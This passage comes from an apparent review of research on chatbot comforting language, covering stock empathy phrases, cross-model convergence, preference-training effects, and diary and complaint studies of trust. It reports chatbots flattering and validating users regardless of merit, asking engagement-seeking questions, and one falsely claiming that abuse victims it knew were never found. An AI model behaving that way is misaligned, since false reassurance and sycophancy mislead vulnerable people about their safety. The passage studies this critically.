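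So the correlation is little more than a reason to run an experiment. Zhan and colleagues overstate it when they call it "direct evidence" that repetition has consequences.

Participants' comments suggest that repetition annoys them most when they have just objected to something. One person was worried about several projects at once, and the chatbot offered seven suggestions. When the person said this was overwhelming, it apologised and offered three more. The person rated that reply "Poor" and called its empathy superficial. The stickiness score would be the same if the person had asked for more ideas, because both cases are advice followed by advice.

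Suh and colleagues also found that conversations with at least one poorly rated reply scored about two-thirds of a point lower for overall empathy on a five-point scale. The effect is large, though the same person gave both ratings within minutes. Reply length had no significant effect on rated empathy.

### Does perceived empathy fade?

Users may find a chatbot less empathic as it repeats the same moves, but the study that Zhan and colleagues cite for their claim that perceived empathy diminishes across turns did not measure change over time. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) asked participants for their ratings only once, after the conversation had ended. People who discussed a news article with a chatbot rated its empathy at 4.0 out of 7, against 5.4 for human partners.

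In *MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025), young Korean adults exchanged answers with GPT-4o to 33 increasingly personal questions, in three stages of about 15 minutes, and rated how close they felt to it after each stage. In the first of two studies, with 29 people, closeness rose at every stage, but in interviews afterwards participants complained of generic validation. One said the chatbot was "just picking keywords from what I said", and noticed that it ended nearly every reply by asking whether to move on to the next question.

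People can apparently notice a formula and still feel closer. The procedure makes this more likely because psychologists designed its questions to bring strangers together. Hong and colleagues found that closeness grew more where stock transitions became rarer (r = −0.39). But closeness also rose over the three stages for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that the stock phrases were holding it back.

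They also avoided asking about empathy directly, so that participants wouldn't start judging it as they went along. But closeness is only a proxy for perceived empathy, because a user could feel closer to a chatbot while finding each new "that sounds hard" a little emptier. These studies don't establish whether perceived empathy fades within a conversation.

There is no sign that people's sense of chatbots' empathy collapses over several days of conversation. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated the empathy of AI chatbots at 68 after five consecutive days of friendly chats with one, and at 52 after a period of journaling. Their trust in chatbots was about the same after both. The ratings were collected only at the end of each period, so they would not show a peak on the second day followed by a decline.

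### Memory and personal instructions

Memory lets a chatbot bring up what a user said earlier, which may make a familiar template feel more personal. In the study by Suh and colleagues, one participant who was worried about a dog's behaviour mentioned sometimes cutting walks short. The chatbot later referred to this, and the participant wrote that it "made me feel heard". Such a reminder counts as paraphrasing, so a chatbot that did this in every reply would score as more repetitive on the stickiness measure.

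One of the four chatbots in that study ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and kept running notes on what the user wanted and had said. Its empathy ratings didn't differ significantly from those of plain GPT-4. The notes may have made up for the weaker model, but the study didn't test GPT-3.5 Turbo without them. They also covered only the current conversation. Memory across sessions is a separate problem, because stickiness is measured separately in each conversation. A chatbot could vary its tactics within each conversation and still open every one with the same sympathy.

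Instructions have a clearer effect. Suh and colleagues gave half of their GPT-4 users a version with a prompt about empathy, which scored 0.35 points higher out of 5 than the version without it. In their second study, with 53 new participants, Hong and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a more casual style before sending it. After the first stage, these participants felt closer to the chatbot than those in the first study had (2.9 against 2.3 out of 7). By the third stage, the difference was no longer significant, and some participants found the chatbot too positive. A change of style may help more at the start of a conversation than forty minutes in.

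Users also write their own instructions. Many participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had told their chatbots not to "glaze" them (slang for heavy flattery). The paper argues that a chatbot that challenges people only when told to, and then goes back to validating them, still validates by default. The user then has to keep noticing the validation and objecting to it, which is a lot to expect of someone who came for comfort.

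## Whether separately built models converge, and why they would

Switching to another company's chatbot helps a user who is tired of stock phrases only if the new chatbot writes differently, and it may not. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which found that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

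Almost a year later, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed some of the same replies and concluded that they don't establish the effect. Neither team set out to study comfort, but their dispute matters here because it is mostly about baselines.

### The original finding

Jiang and colleagues took short English requests from the WildChat collection and, with help from GPT-4o, picked out about 26,000 that have many reasonable answers and no single correct one. Examples include requests for a metaphor involving time, a blurb introducing an invented religion, and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. More than 70 models answered a benchmark of 100 requests. The main comparison covers 25 of those models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

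The team measured similarity by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Saha and colleagues used. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. They used 0.8 as the threshold for convergence.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests typically scored 0.1 to 0.2. Even with min-p, a way of choosing each next word that is meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

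To measure homogeneity across models, they pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, found the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model. In the paper's best-known example, the metaphors for time fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

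### The missing human baseline

The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) wrote in its award announcement that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might produce ten different ones. That is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. Human writers might therefore also choose it very often, in which case the models would be reproducing a human habit.

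Schaeffer and colleagues didn't fill this gap either. They collected a small set of answers from crowdworkers but left it out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers. The freelancers who wrote comforting replies for Gueorguieva and colleagues may also have used chatbots, and this problem will probably make human baselines harder to collect every year.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. A blurb for a religion and an answer about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two competent writers answering the same request would look alike by comparison. They therefore built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To sort the answers by idea, they had Claude Fable 5 label the texts for 15 requests and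 used a clustering program to group the embeddings for all 50 requests in their sample.

| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labeled by Claude) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by clustering) | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | 28% to 44% |

A score above 0.8 often means only that two answers are about the same thing. The score is also a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the first scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

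Some of the effect remains. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends do too, same-request pairs cross the threshold about 1.4 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also give a larger ratio, between two and three, using the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported for min-p. The smaller ratio seems fairer because both of its figures appear to come from the same pool of answers, though it slightly understates the contrast, since "all pairs" includes the pairs with different ideas.

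Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter baseline also has a weakness, because it consists entirely of model answers. If all models write in one register, that shared style raises the similarity of answers with different ideas, and the added similarity becomes part of the baseline.

The count of eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the answers did not differ by model, the expected count would be about 22 of the 25 models, the same as for 50 answers drawn at random from the pool. Eight lies between that and the minimum of one, and nobody has worked out the equivalent count for 25 human writers.

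### What survived

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the river was the dominant image. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and 80.5% used a river. In the 2,150 original answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% did. The next most common image in those answers was a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving images made up 3.3%. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, mainly because no other image was nearly as common as the river.

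The new answers look more varied than they are because 132 of them offered several metaphors. Of the 617 that used only one, 85% used the river.

Time is an extreme case, however. Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics, and the most common idea accounted for 68% of the sampled answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. Similarity within each model also remained high, averaging 0.805 across the twelve topics. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported, so the newer models show no sign of having become more varied.

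Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers would need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reject this because the failure of one sampling method is not evidence that others would fail, and they found no gain in diversity from min-p when they reanalyzed its inventors' own data. They also reworded the request in five ways, all of which raised measured diversity. In the most effective version, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, which increased the effective rank of one model's answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) from 17 to 29.

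The rewordings increased variety within each model much more than they increased the distance between models. On the measure closest to the one Jiang and colleagues used, the distance between models didn't grow. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, although the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether the answers got better or worse.

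Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. They revised their paper on 6 October 2026, a week after the critique came out, but didn't cite it. In the revision, they call the weaver group "secondary", where the first version had "just two primary clusters", and concede that embeddings may miss some of the variety in creative writing.

### What the dispute means for comfort

The most serious objection to the hivemind finding, the lack of human answers, doesn't apply to supportive language. Gueorguieva and colleagues had human replies to the same posts, and these fit their template much less often than the models' replies did. Saha and colleagues also had human replies, though both baselines are imperfect.

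But they were mostly used to compare each model with a crowd, which tests homogeneity within a model. Testing homogeneity across models requires one reply to the same post from each of several models, and one from each of several people for comparison. The first template study has almost exactly the right data, with three models and about three freelancers answering each of 101 posts, but its match rates come from comparing each reply with a pattern, not with the other replies to the same post.

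Bergner and colleagues compared replies that four models and human writers gave to people who had received online abuse. The amount of validation varied far less among the models' replies than among the human ones. If that comparison pools all four models, their averages can't have been far apart. However, GPT-4o scored the replies, and its scores may be more sensitive to differences between human writers than to differences between models.

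There is also evidence that models differ. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) analysed supportive messages from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral, and described the models' styles as "distinct" and predictable, based on their punctuation, emojis and use of certain words. In 2026 Claude invited users to reflect far more often than Gemini did. Chatbots most likely share their main moves and the strength of their validation, but differ in surface style and in how often they invite reflection.

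Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline would need changing before anyone used it on comfort. Suppose two chatbots both write that they are sorry and that the feeling makes sense, but one then suggests calling a friend and the other suggests a walk. Sorting by idea counts these replies as different, so the sympathy they share becomes part of the baseline. This sorting suits metaphors, where people care about the idea, but users complain about the shared opening in comforting replies.

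### Five proposed causes

These explanations are compatible, and only preference training has had much direct testing. In preference training, a model learns to give the answers that human or automated raters score higher.

| Proposed cause | How it would make chatbots comfort people alike | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared training text | Developers use much of the same text, so their models learn the same common phrases | No; Jiang and colleagues suggest it |
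| Counselling conventions in that text | Models copy the habit of restating and validating before advising | No |
| Preference training | Raters reward familiar wording, and training amplifies it | Partly, but not on comforting replies |
| Training on other models' output | One model's habits pass to the next | Not as a cause of likeness between models |
| Company rules for distressed users | Similar rules call for sympathy, caution and referral to professionals | No |

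Jiang and colleagues say they haven't established a cause. They plan to run their requests on base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. If base models from different developers already gave similar answers, shared training text would be the likely reason. Similarity that appeared only after later training would suggest that the later training caused it.

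The models' mix of tactics closely matches that of the freelancers with psychology training, which is one piece of circumstantial evidence that the models learned the tactics from counselling text. But both groups were told to be empathic, and that instruction alone could produce the resemblance. A proper test would train two models on data that differs only in the amount of counselling text.

Developers often train models on other models' output because model-written examples are cheap. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that link this practice to less varied output from the trained model. Some developers try to avoid this by collecting examples from several models, but Jiang and colleagues warn that the mixture will be less varied than developers expect if those models already produce similar output.

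Hidden company instructions inside a finished product can't be the whole explanation. Llama and Qwen also fit the template, and anyone can download and run them without such instructions. GPT-4 Turbo usually followed the template's opening when Saha and colleagues gave it only the post. Company rules could still have shaped the training, and a company can change its chatbot's manner for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in 2026. The stock refusals that some office workers received also look like the result of a rule, though that is a guess from their wording.

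### How a preference for familiar wording narrows replies

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise account of what preference training might do. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters score familiar wording slightly higher than it deserves, a model trained on their scores will use it more often, even where an unusual phrase is just as good.

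The argument takes only a few lines. Let `p(y)` be the probability that the base model gives reply `y`. Because a base model has learned to predict ordinary text, a high `p(y)` means that the reply is typical. Let `u(y)` be how good the reply really is. The score that raters give is then

`r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)`

where α is the strength of their bias towards typical text. If α is zero, they judge only quality.

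Preference training pushes the model towards replies with high scores but also penalises it for drifting away from the base model. The strength of that penalty is β. A standard result gives the best compromise, writing `q(y)` for the trained model's probability and ∝ for "is proportional to":

`q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)`

Now put the first formula into the second. The exponential of `(α / β) log p(y)` is just `p(y)` raised to the power α/β, so

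`q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)`

The last factor is the same for all equally good replies, so it cancels out when comparing them. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than one, which makes common replies more common and rare ones rarer. Without the bias, the power would be one, and preference training would not change how the model chooses among equally good replies.

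Suppose a base model has three equally good ways to open a reply, and α equals β, so that the power is two.

| Opening | Base model | Squared | After rescaling to sum to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm so sorry to hear that" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| "That sounds exhausting" | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| "What a rotten week" | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The squares add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column (which sums to 1.01 because of rounding). The favourite has gone from half of all replies to two-thirds, although nobody thinks it is better than the others. Using the fifth power instead of the square would bring it to 92%.

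This seems especially likely to happen with comfort. A wrong arithmetic answer is worse than a right one however familiar it sounds, but there are dozens of decent ways to tell someone that their week sounds awful, and the choice among them can depend on familiarity.

The derivation explains why a single model's phrasing narrows, but it explains agreement between models only if their base models already favour the same phrase. If two models both start from the probabilities in the table, the chance that they open the same way rises from 38% before the squaring to 50% after it. If the first two probabilities are swapped in the second model, so that its most likely opening is "That sounds exhausting", the chance falls slightly, from 34% to 32%. The bias can therefore make separately built chatbots sound more alike only if shared training text, or something else, gives them the same most likely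 phrase to begin with.

### How strong the evidence for this bias is

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request and having equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 when typicality was measured with a base version of Llama 3.1, and 0.65 with a base version of GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of its pair than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

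This is good evidence that typical answers get higher ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in quality. Clear, well-organised writing is probably also more predictable to a base model, and raters may be right to prefer it. Matching the pairs on clarity too would strengthen the case for a bias. The dataset also covers general requests, and raters might judge comforting replies differently, since a stock phrase could count against an answer there.

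The size of α is another problem. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.57 from the *average* log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, the estimate therefore has to be divided by 100. With β set at 0.1 for illustration, the power is about 1.06, and the favourite in the table would rise from 50% to 51%. Without the division, the power would be 6.7 and the share 97%. The estimate supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show that it is large.

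Something in the later stages of training reduces the variety of models' output. Zhang and colleagues found this by comparing successive stages of training, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which training on human feedback left models less varied than training on example answers alone. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on getting more varied output from models, cites Karouzos and colleagues for the point that later training data, the model's learned weights and the way it picks its words can all affect this loss of variety. Familiarity bias is only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues also mention that models can overfit when trained on example answers, that rigid chat formats may restrict them, and that the usual training method tends to amplify majority preferences even when raters are unbiased.

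Automated raters may add to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models, programs that stand in for human raters during training. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when people had found the answers about equally good. A reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher will push a chatbot towards that answer. But some of the drop is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when the answers are close in quality. Jiang and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on these scores to see whether its answers narrowed.

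Preference training appears to hide a model's variety more than it destroys it. When Zhang and colleagues asked trained models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, they found 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing. They estimated that this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be responsible for the gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. A person in distress normally gets one reply, which will tend to be the model's most probable one.

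## What diaries, chat logs and complaints show about trust

Comparing texts can't show how people respond to this kind of comfort when they rely on it week after week. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and read their chats alongside their own accounts. Most participants said that learning to steer the chatbot was part of how they came to trust it. The chats were full of validation, praise and promises to be there for them, but it's much harder to tell whether this language made anyone more trusting.

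### How 24 regular users came to trust chatbots

Volpato and colleagues recruited adults who weren't taking medication for their mental health. Half were aged 18 to 24, and three-quarters lived in the UK. For two weeks, participants filled in a form after each emotional conversation with the chatbot they normally used, recording why they had turned to it, how they felt, and what in the replies had affected their trust. They wrote 92 entries, and everyone then gave an interview. All but two also shared transcripts, 75 in total.

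The researchers arranged participants' accounts into stages. Some participants were sceptical at first and saw no point in telling a robot about their feelings, while a few assumed that AI was here to stay and wanted to keep up. Nine first used chatbots for other tasks and then started discussing personal subjects, "accidentally", as one put it. Eleven checked the information they received, for instance by asking for references or comparing it with what a doctor had told them.

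Seventeen participants trusted the chatbot more once they had learned to shape its replies. After one chat, a participant the paper calls Xiam reported feeling "a little bit of unseen/disconnection". Xiam then rewrote the chatbot's instructions and "felt more seen" the next time. Nearly everyone (22) had come to think of the chatbot as part person and part machine, and 21 said they controlled the conversation or judged the answers for themselves. For 11, using it eventually became a habit or something like a friendship. After six months, another participant, Leigh, would pick up the phone almost automatically for an "emotional dump".

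The stages are a composite, and Volpato and colleagues don't trace any one person through all of them. Fewer than half of the participants described the last one. Participants also described the early stages from memory, because two weeks of diaries was too short to record trust as it began.

Users can justify their trust in a chatbot's information by checking a reference, but they have no similar way to check whether a comforting sentence really responds to them. Xiam felt more seen by the new replies despite knowing that they followed instructions Xiam had written.

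### The language in the transcripts

The chatbots' messages averaged 266 words, and the users' averaged 38. Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots' language was personalised, positive and persuasive throughout the transcripts. The counts below are out of the 22 people who shared transcripts and refer to kinds of language, not exact phrases.

| Feature | What the chatbots did | Example | People |
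| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | Asked personal questions | "Want to tell me more about what's been going on?" | 16 |
| Personalised | Reflected the user's feelings | "That must've felt..." | 14 |
| Personalised | Used the user's own style or a nickname | "mate" | 10 |
| Positive | Praised and encouraged | "how damn resilient you are" | 16 |
| Positive | Called the feeling normal or reasonable | "totally understandable" | 15 |
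| Positive | Agreed emphatically | "You're absolutely right" | 6 |
| Persuasive | Promised to be available | "I'll always be here for you" | 12 |
| Persuasive | Made confident claims | "with extreme precision" | 11 |
| Persuasive | Claimed to be present or to have feelings | "I feel this in my bones" | 8 |
| Persuasive | Used dramatic language | "This. Is. Infuriating" | 7 |

Some of the confident claims were false. A participant called Owen had cut off an abusive relative who knew Owen's address, and was afraid the relative would turn up. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that none of them "have been found or harassed by their abusers". It had no such experience. Such a claim is worse than a stock phrase, because someone who believed it might take fewer precautions.

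### Whether the language builds trust

Volpato and colleagues argue that this language supports trust in several ways. Naming a person's feelings probably makes them feel heard, and users get a sense of control when the chatbot writes less after being told to. Confident phrasing may be one reason some participants thought of AI as objective. Phrases such as "I'm here" remind users that the chatbot is always available, which participants often gave as a reason for relying on it.

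They also suggest that the same language makes it easier to forget that the speaker is a machine trained to converse like a person, though the evidence for this is weaker. Nearly all the participants described the chatbot's machine-like side when interviewed, but one of the first questions asked them to explain what generative AI is, which would have reminded them that it was a machine. Syrl compared the chatbot to a best friend but also said that it didn't really understand, and found this "a bit difficult to face", so people can evidently hold both views. To find out whether people forget during a conversation, researchers would have to ask them while it is happening.

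Volpato and colleagues call the language "homogeneous", but they didn't measure how similar the replies were. One researcher read the transcripts for recurring themes, and the team reported only those that applied to at least a quarter of the participants, so the method was bound to find repetition. They also had no human messages for comparison.

Validation appeared in the transcripts of 15 of 22 people. If chatbots consistently validated users in about nine out of ten replies, as the models in the single-reply studies did, almost everyone should have received some. Either real chats contain less validation than those studies suggest, or counting themes misses a lot of it. The count also doesn't distinguish between people who received one validating phrase and people who received fifty.

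The study also did not test whether the chatbots' replies made people feel better. Almost all the participants (22 of 24) reported feeling better during or after their chats, but they had chosen to use chatbots this way, and people who found the replies hollow would mostly have stopped before the study began. Some participants also said that typing out their feelings was a relief, which would be true whatever the chatbot wrote back.

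The diary form asked people to rate their trust out of five after each chat. Volpato and colleagues don't relate these ratings to the chatbot's wording, but their data is available, so someone could check whether people trusted the chatbot more after chats with more validation or more promises. With 75 transcripts from 22 people, this would only be a rough first look.

### Questions and promises

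In the diary study, the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages in 42 of the 75 conversations, and it promised 12 people that it would be there. This conflicts with Gueorguieva and colleagues' finding that models rarely asked questions or offered personal help.

The findings on promises may not conflict, because a chatbot has many chances to make a promise during a conversation. If one reply in ten contains a promise, someone who receives eight replies has a 57% chance of seeing at least one. That is close to the share of people who did see one (12 of 22, or 55%).

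The number of replies doesn't explain the questions as easily. If each reply had a one in ten chance of containing a question, 27% of conversations would have one in the first three replies, but the actual figure is 56%. To reach 56%, about one reply in four would need to contain a question.

Users' own settings explain some of the questions. Three participants had looked for platforms or prompts that would make the chatbot respond like a therapist, and 82 of the 95 replies they received contained personal questions. But even without their 11 conversations, at least 31 of the other 64 (48%) had an early question.

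The task probably matters more. Gueorguieva and colleagues' models each wrote a single reply to a Reddit post. Such posts usually tell a whole story, and asking a question was pointless because nobody would answer it. But someone who types only that they've been feeling a little low has given the chatbot almost nothing else to respond to.

Replies from newer models may also include more questions, as Notsu and colleagues' results suggest. The diary form recorded which chatbot people had used but not which version, so we can't separate the effect of model version from the effect of a real conversation. Testing one model on the same problems, written both as full posts and as short opening messages, would help to separate the two.

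### People who keep using what they doubt

Users don't always take the questions as a sign of interest. *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a study from the Data & Society Research Institute, followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. All 18 gave interviews, eight kept diaries for four weeks, and some also took part in focus groups and exit interviews. One participant compared the questions at the end of every chat to the tricks social media companies use to hold people's attention. Another told the chatbot to stop asking, and it replied that it wouldn't bother them.

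The questions can also harm people who already keep going over a problem. One woman said that they "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist then resolved what the chatbot had amplified. Another participant thought the chatbot had encouraged her to dissect every small situation when she could have moved on much faster. In the diary study, questions like these were counted as personalisation, and they may have helped some people feel understood.

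The 18 participants had similar doubts about validation. After months of use, one felt that the chatbot would tell her she was right whatever she said. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' posts about ChatGPT, also found that some users felt its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position.

Repetition could plausibly reduce trust because praise is informative only if the giver might have withheld it. A user who receives "that makes sense" every time learns nothing from hearing it again, however sincere it sounds. Some users welcomed the affirmation, though, including one who claimed to be a mental health professional.

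People who had lost trust often kept using the chatbot. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even the reduced rate an online service offered. Another worried that friends get tired of someone who is always complaining. The paper warns against treating continued use as evidence of trust. This matters for company records, where people who come back because they have nobody else to talk to look the same as satisfied users.

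The study also includes a case that resembles emotional dependence. One man had built a romantic persona over several months and regularly talked to it for hours. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and called it an addiction. He attributed this to the chatbot's willingness to talk through his emotions without judging him. His account points to warmth and heavy use, with no evidence that repeated phrases played a part.

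When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind the persona, he said the company had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another platform and got "a xerox of a Xerox". For him, at least, chatbots were not interchangeable, even if they might give similar replies to a stranger's post.

The researchers acknowledge that the participants volunteered and may be unusually reflective, and that keeping a diary may have drawn their attention to habits they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also say they began with the view that existing rules for AI are inadequate. They attribute the validation and the questions to companies' wish for engagement, but they base this claim on participants' impressions and earlier research, not internal company records.

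### "You're not broken"

Complaints about comforting phrases led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in early 2026. In October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, the company had trained GPT-5 Instant, then the everyday version of ChatGPT, to detect distress better and to answer in language that "feels supportive and grounding". OpenAI doesn't say whether this training shaped GPT-5.2 Instant, the later model that people complained about.

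Users found the same generation of ChatGPT models both too soothing and too cold. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026) reports that Reddit users said ChatGPT "infantilized" them by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information. It told them to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling", and some cancelled their subscriptions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a 'step backwards' by disappointed early users* reports that others called GPT-5.2 "boring" and "too corporate" within a day of its release.

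OpenAI adjusted the tone of its Instant models three times in six weeks. In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February more "measured and grounded". On 3 March it released GPT-5.3 Instant. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admits that the older model could sound "cringe" and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and promises fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

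The announcement shows how both models answered someone who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2's reply began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." GPT-5.3's reply left this line out, and OpenAI presents the new reply as going straight to the answer.

OpenAI removed a phrase but kept the empathy tactic. The new reply still opens with reassurance that plenty of smart, attractive people struggle with dating there, usually not because there's "something wrong with them". Further down is the line "You might not be the problem", and the explanation ends with "Not a personal failure."

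GPT-5.3's reply also included assumptions, presumably based on earlier chats, that the user tends to want authenticity and depth and was about to move to New York. Both replies end by asking about the user's dating life. This is one example that the company chose, but it shows that a ChatGPT model's first reply can include personal questions.

### Why reassurance can offend

A chatbot that says "You're not broken" is responding to a worry the person may never have had. Someone who asked about dating may reasonably wonder why the chatbot brought it up.

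In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*, a user describes telling ChatGPT about doctors who had blamed a physical problem on mental illness. ChatGPT then began to say "you're not crazy" in every second conversation of that kind. The user thought the phrase was meant kindly, but felt that repeating it so often implied the opposite. When the user asked it to stop, ChatGPT said it would never speak about their mental state again, which also hurt, because they liked discussing their feelings.

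This is one of the few accounts in which repetition itself seems to cause offence. The phrase came from something the user had said, so memory and personalisation can evidently produce stock phrases as well as prevent them.

In another thread, *ChatGPT Needs to Stop Simulating Empathy by Overwriting the User's Voice*, a user who was only discussing a problem with a product objected when ChatGPT said it was reasonable to be tired or rushed. The user felt neither, and blamed an "emotional support/padding" template. In their own language, which wasn't English, "Let's..." sounded like a boss giving orders. Fresher wording wouldn't have helped, because the user objected to getting comfort they hadn't asked for.

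A company that trains a model to look for distress can expect some misplaced comfort. If one conversation in a hundred involves real distress, and the model recognises 90% of these but misreads 5% of the others as distress, about 85% of its calming replies will go to people who didn't need calming. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever distress is rare. The company can reduce it by making the model less ready to offer comfort, but the model will then miss more people who need it.

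People can react in opposite ways to the same chatbot. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people see stressful situations differently. One participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another could tell it was a bot but felt that it was "trying to be understanding". *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested a supportive chatbot that displayed its "thinking" to users. One person said that this let them be more open with it, while others found the display of emotion "patronizing" or "inauthentic". Some of the difference therefore comes from what people already believe about machines.

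### What complaints can't show

Complaints are good evidence that a reaction exists, and often of its cause. They can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and said nothing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people rely on the company's Instant model. If 200 million users made 10,000 complaints, it could be that only those 10,000 people were annoyed, or that half of all users were annoyed and one in 10,000 of them complained.

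The people who post are also unusual. Someone who likes being told that their feelings make sense has little reason to start a thread about it until the company removes the phrase. In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a user praised that model for emotional support and its warm, consistent tone. In the last reply in the thread about "padding", a user begged OpenAI to keep the sympathetic tone for the sake of someone who used ChatGPT for emotional support. Complaints therefore tend to follow changes in tone, whether the chatbot has become warmer or colder.

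Complaints about stock phrases continued after GPT-5.3. Two weeks after that model's release, OpenAI cut back teasing offers such as "If you want...", and on 28 May it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, the next everyday model. One user then posted *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, complaining of "patronizing, forced phrases" like "I understand why you think that way". The user also said the forum was locking most such posts, which, if true, means the number of complaints depends partly on the moderators.

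Complaints may also spread by imitation. Once a phrase becomes a joke on Reddit, people who had barely noticed it will start to see it everywhere, so a hundred posts about "you're not broken" may not all be independent reports.

OpenAI could get a much better estimate by asking a random sample of users what they thought of a reassuring reply just after they read it. Comparing the two models this way still wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording, because GPT-5.3 Instant also refused fewer requests and made fewer factual errors. The announcement gives percentages for the drop in errors, but no figures for how users reacted to the new tone.

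## How readers rate AI comfort in experiments

People who complain about a chatbot are self-selected, but in an experiment the researchers decide who reads which message. When people don't know who wrote a comforting message, they usually rate AI messages as more empathic than human ones. They give lower ratings when they believe an AI wrote the message, and many would still rather hear from a person. Most of these experiments measured reactions to single messages or short chats, so they are better evidence of how people judge a reply than of what it's like to rely on such replies.

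### Ratings without a label

In the most common design, according to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, researchers collect AI and human replies to short descriptions of someone who needs support. A separate group then rates how empathic each reply seems. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies discussed in the column, concludes that people rate AI language as more empathic than human language, even when the humans are trained supporters such as crisis-line responders.

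Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a meta-analysis in which short AI replies were rated an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than human ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

*AI Chatbots Versus Human Healthcare Professionals*, a review by Howcroft et al. (2025), found 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals on empathy. AI scored significantly higher in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology.

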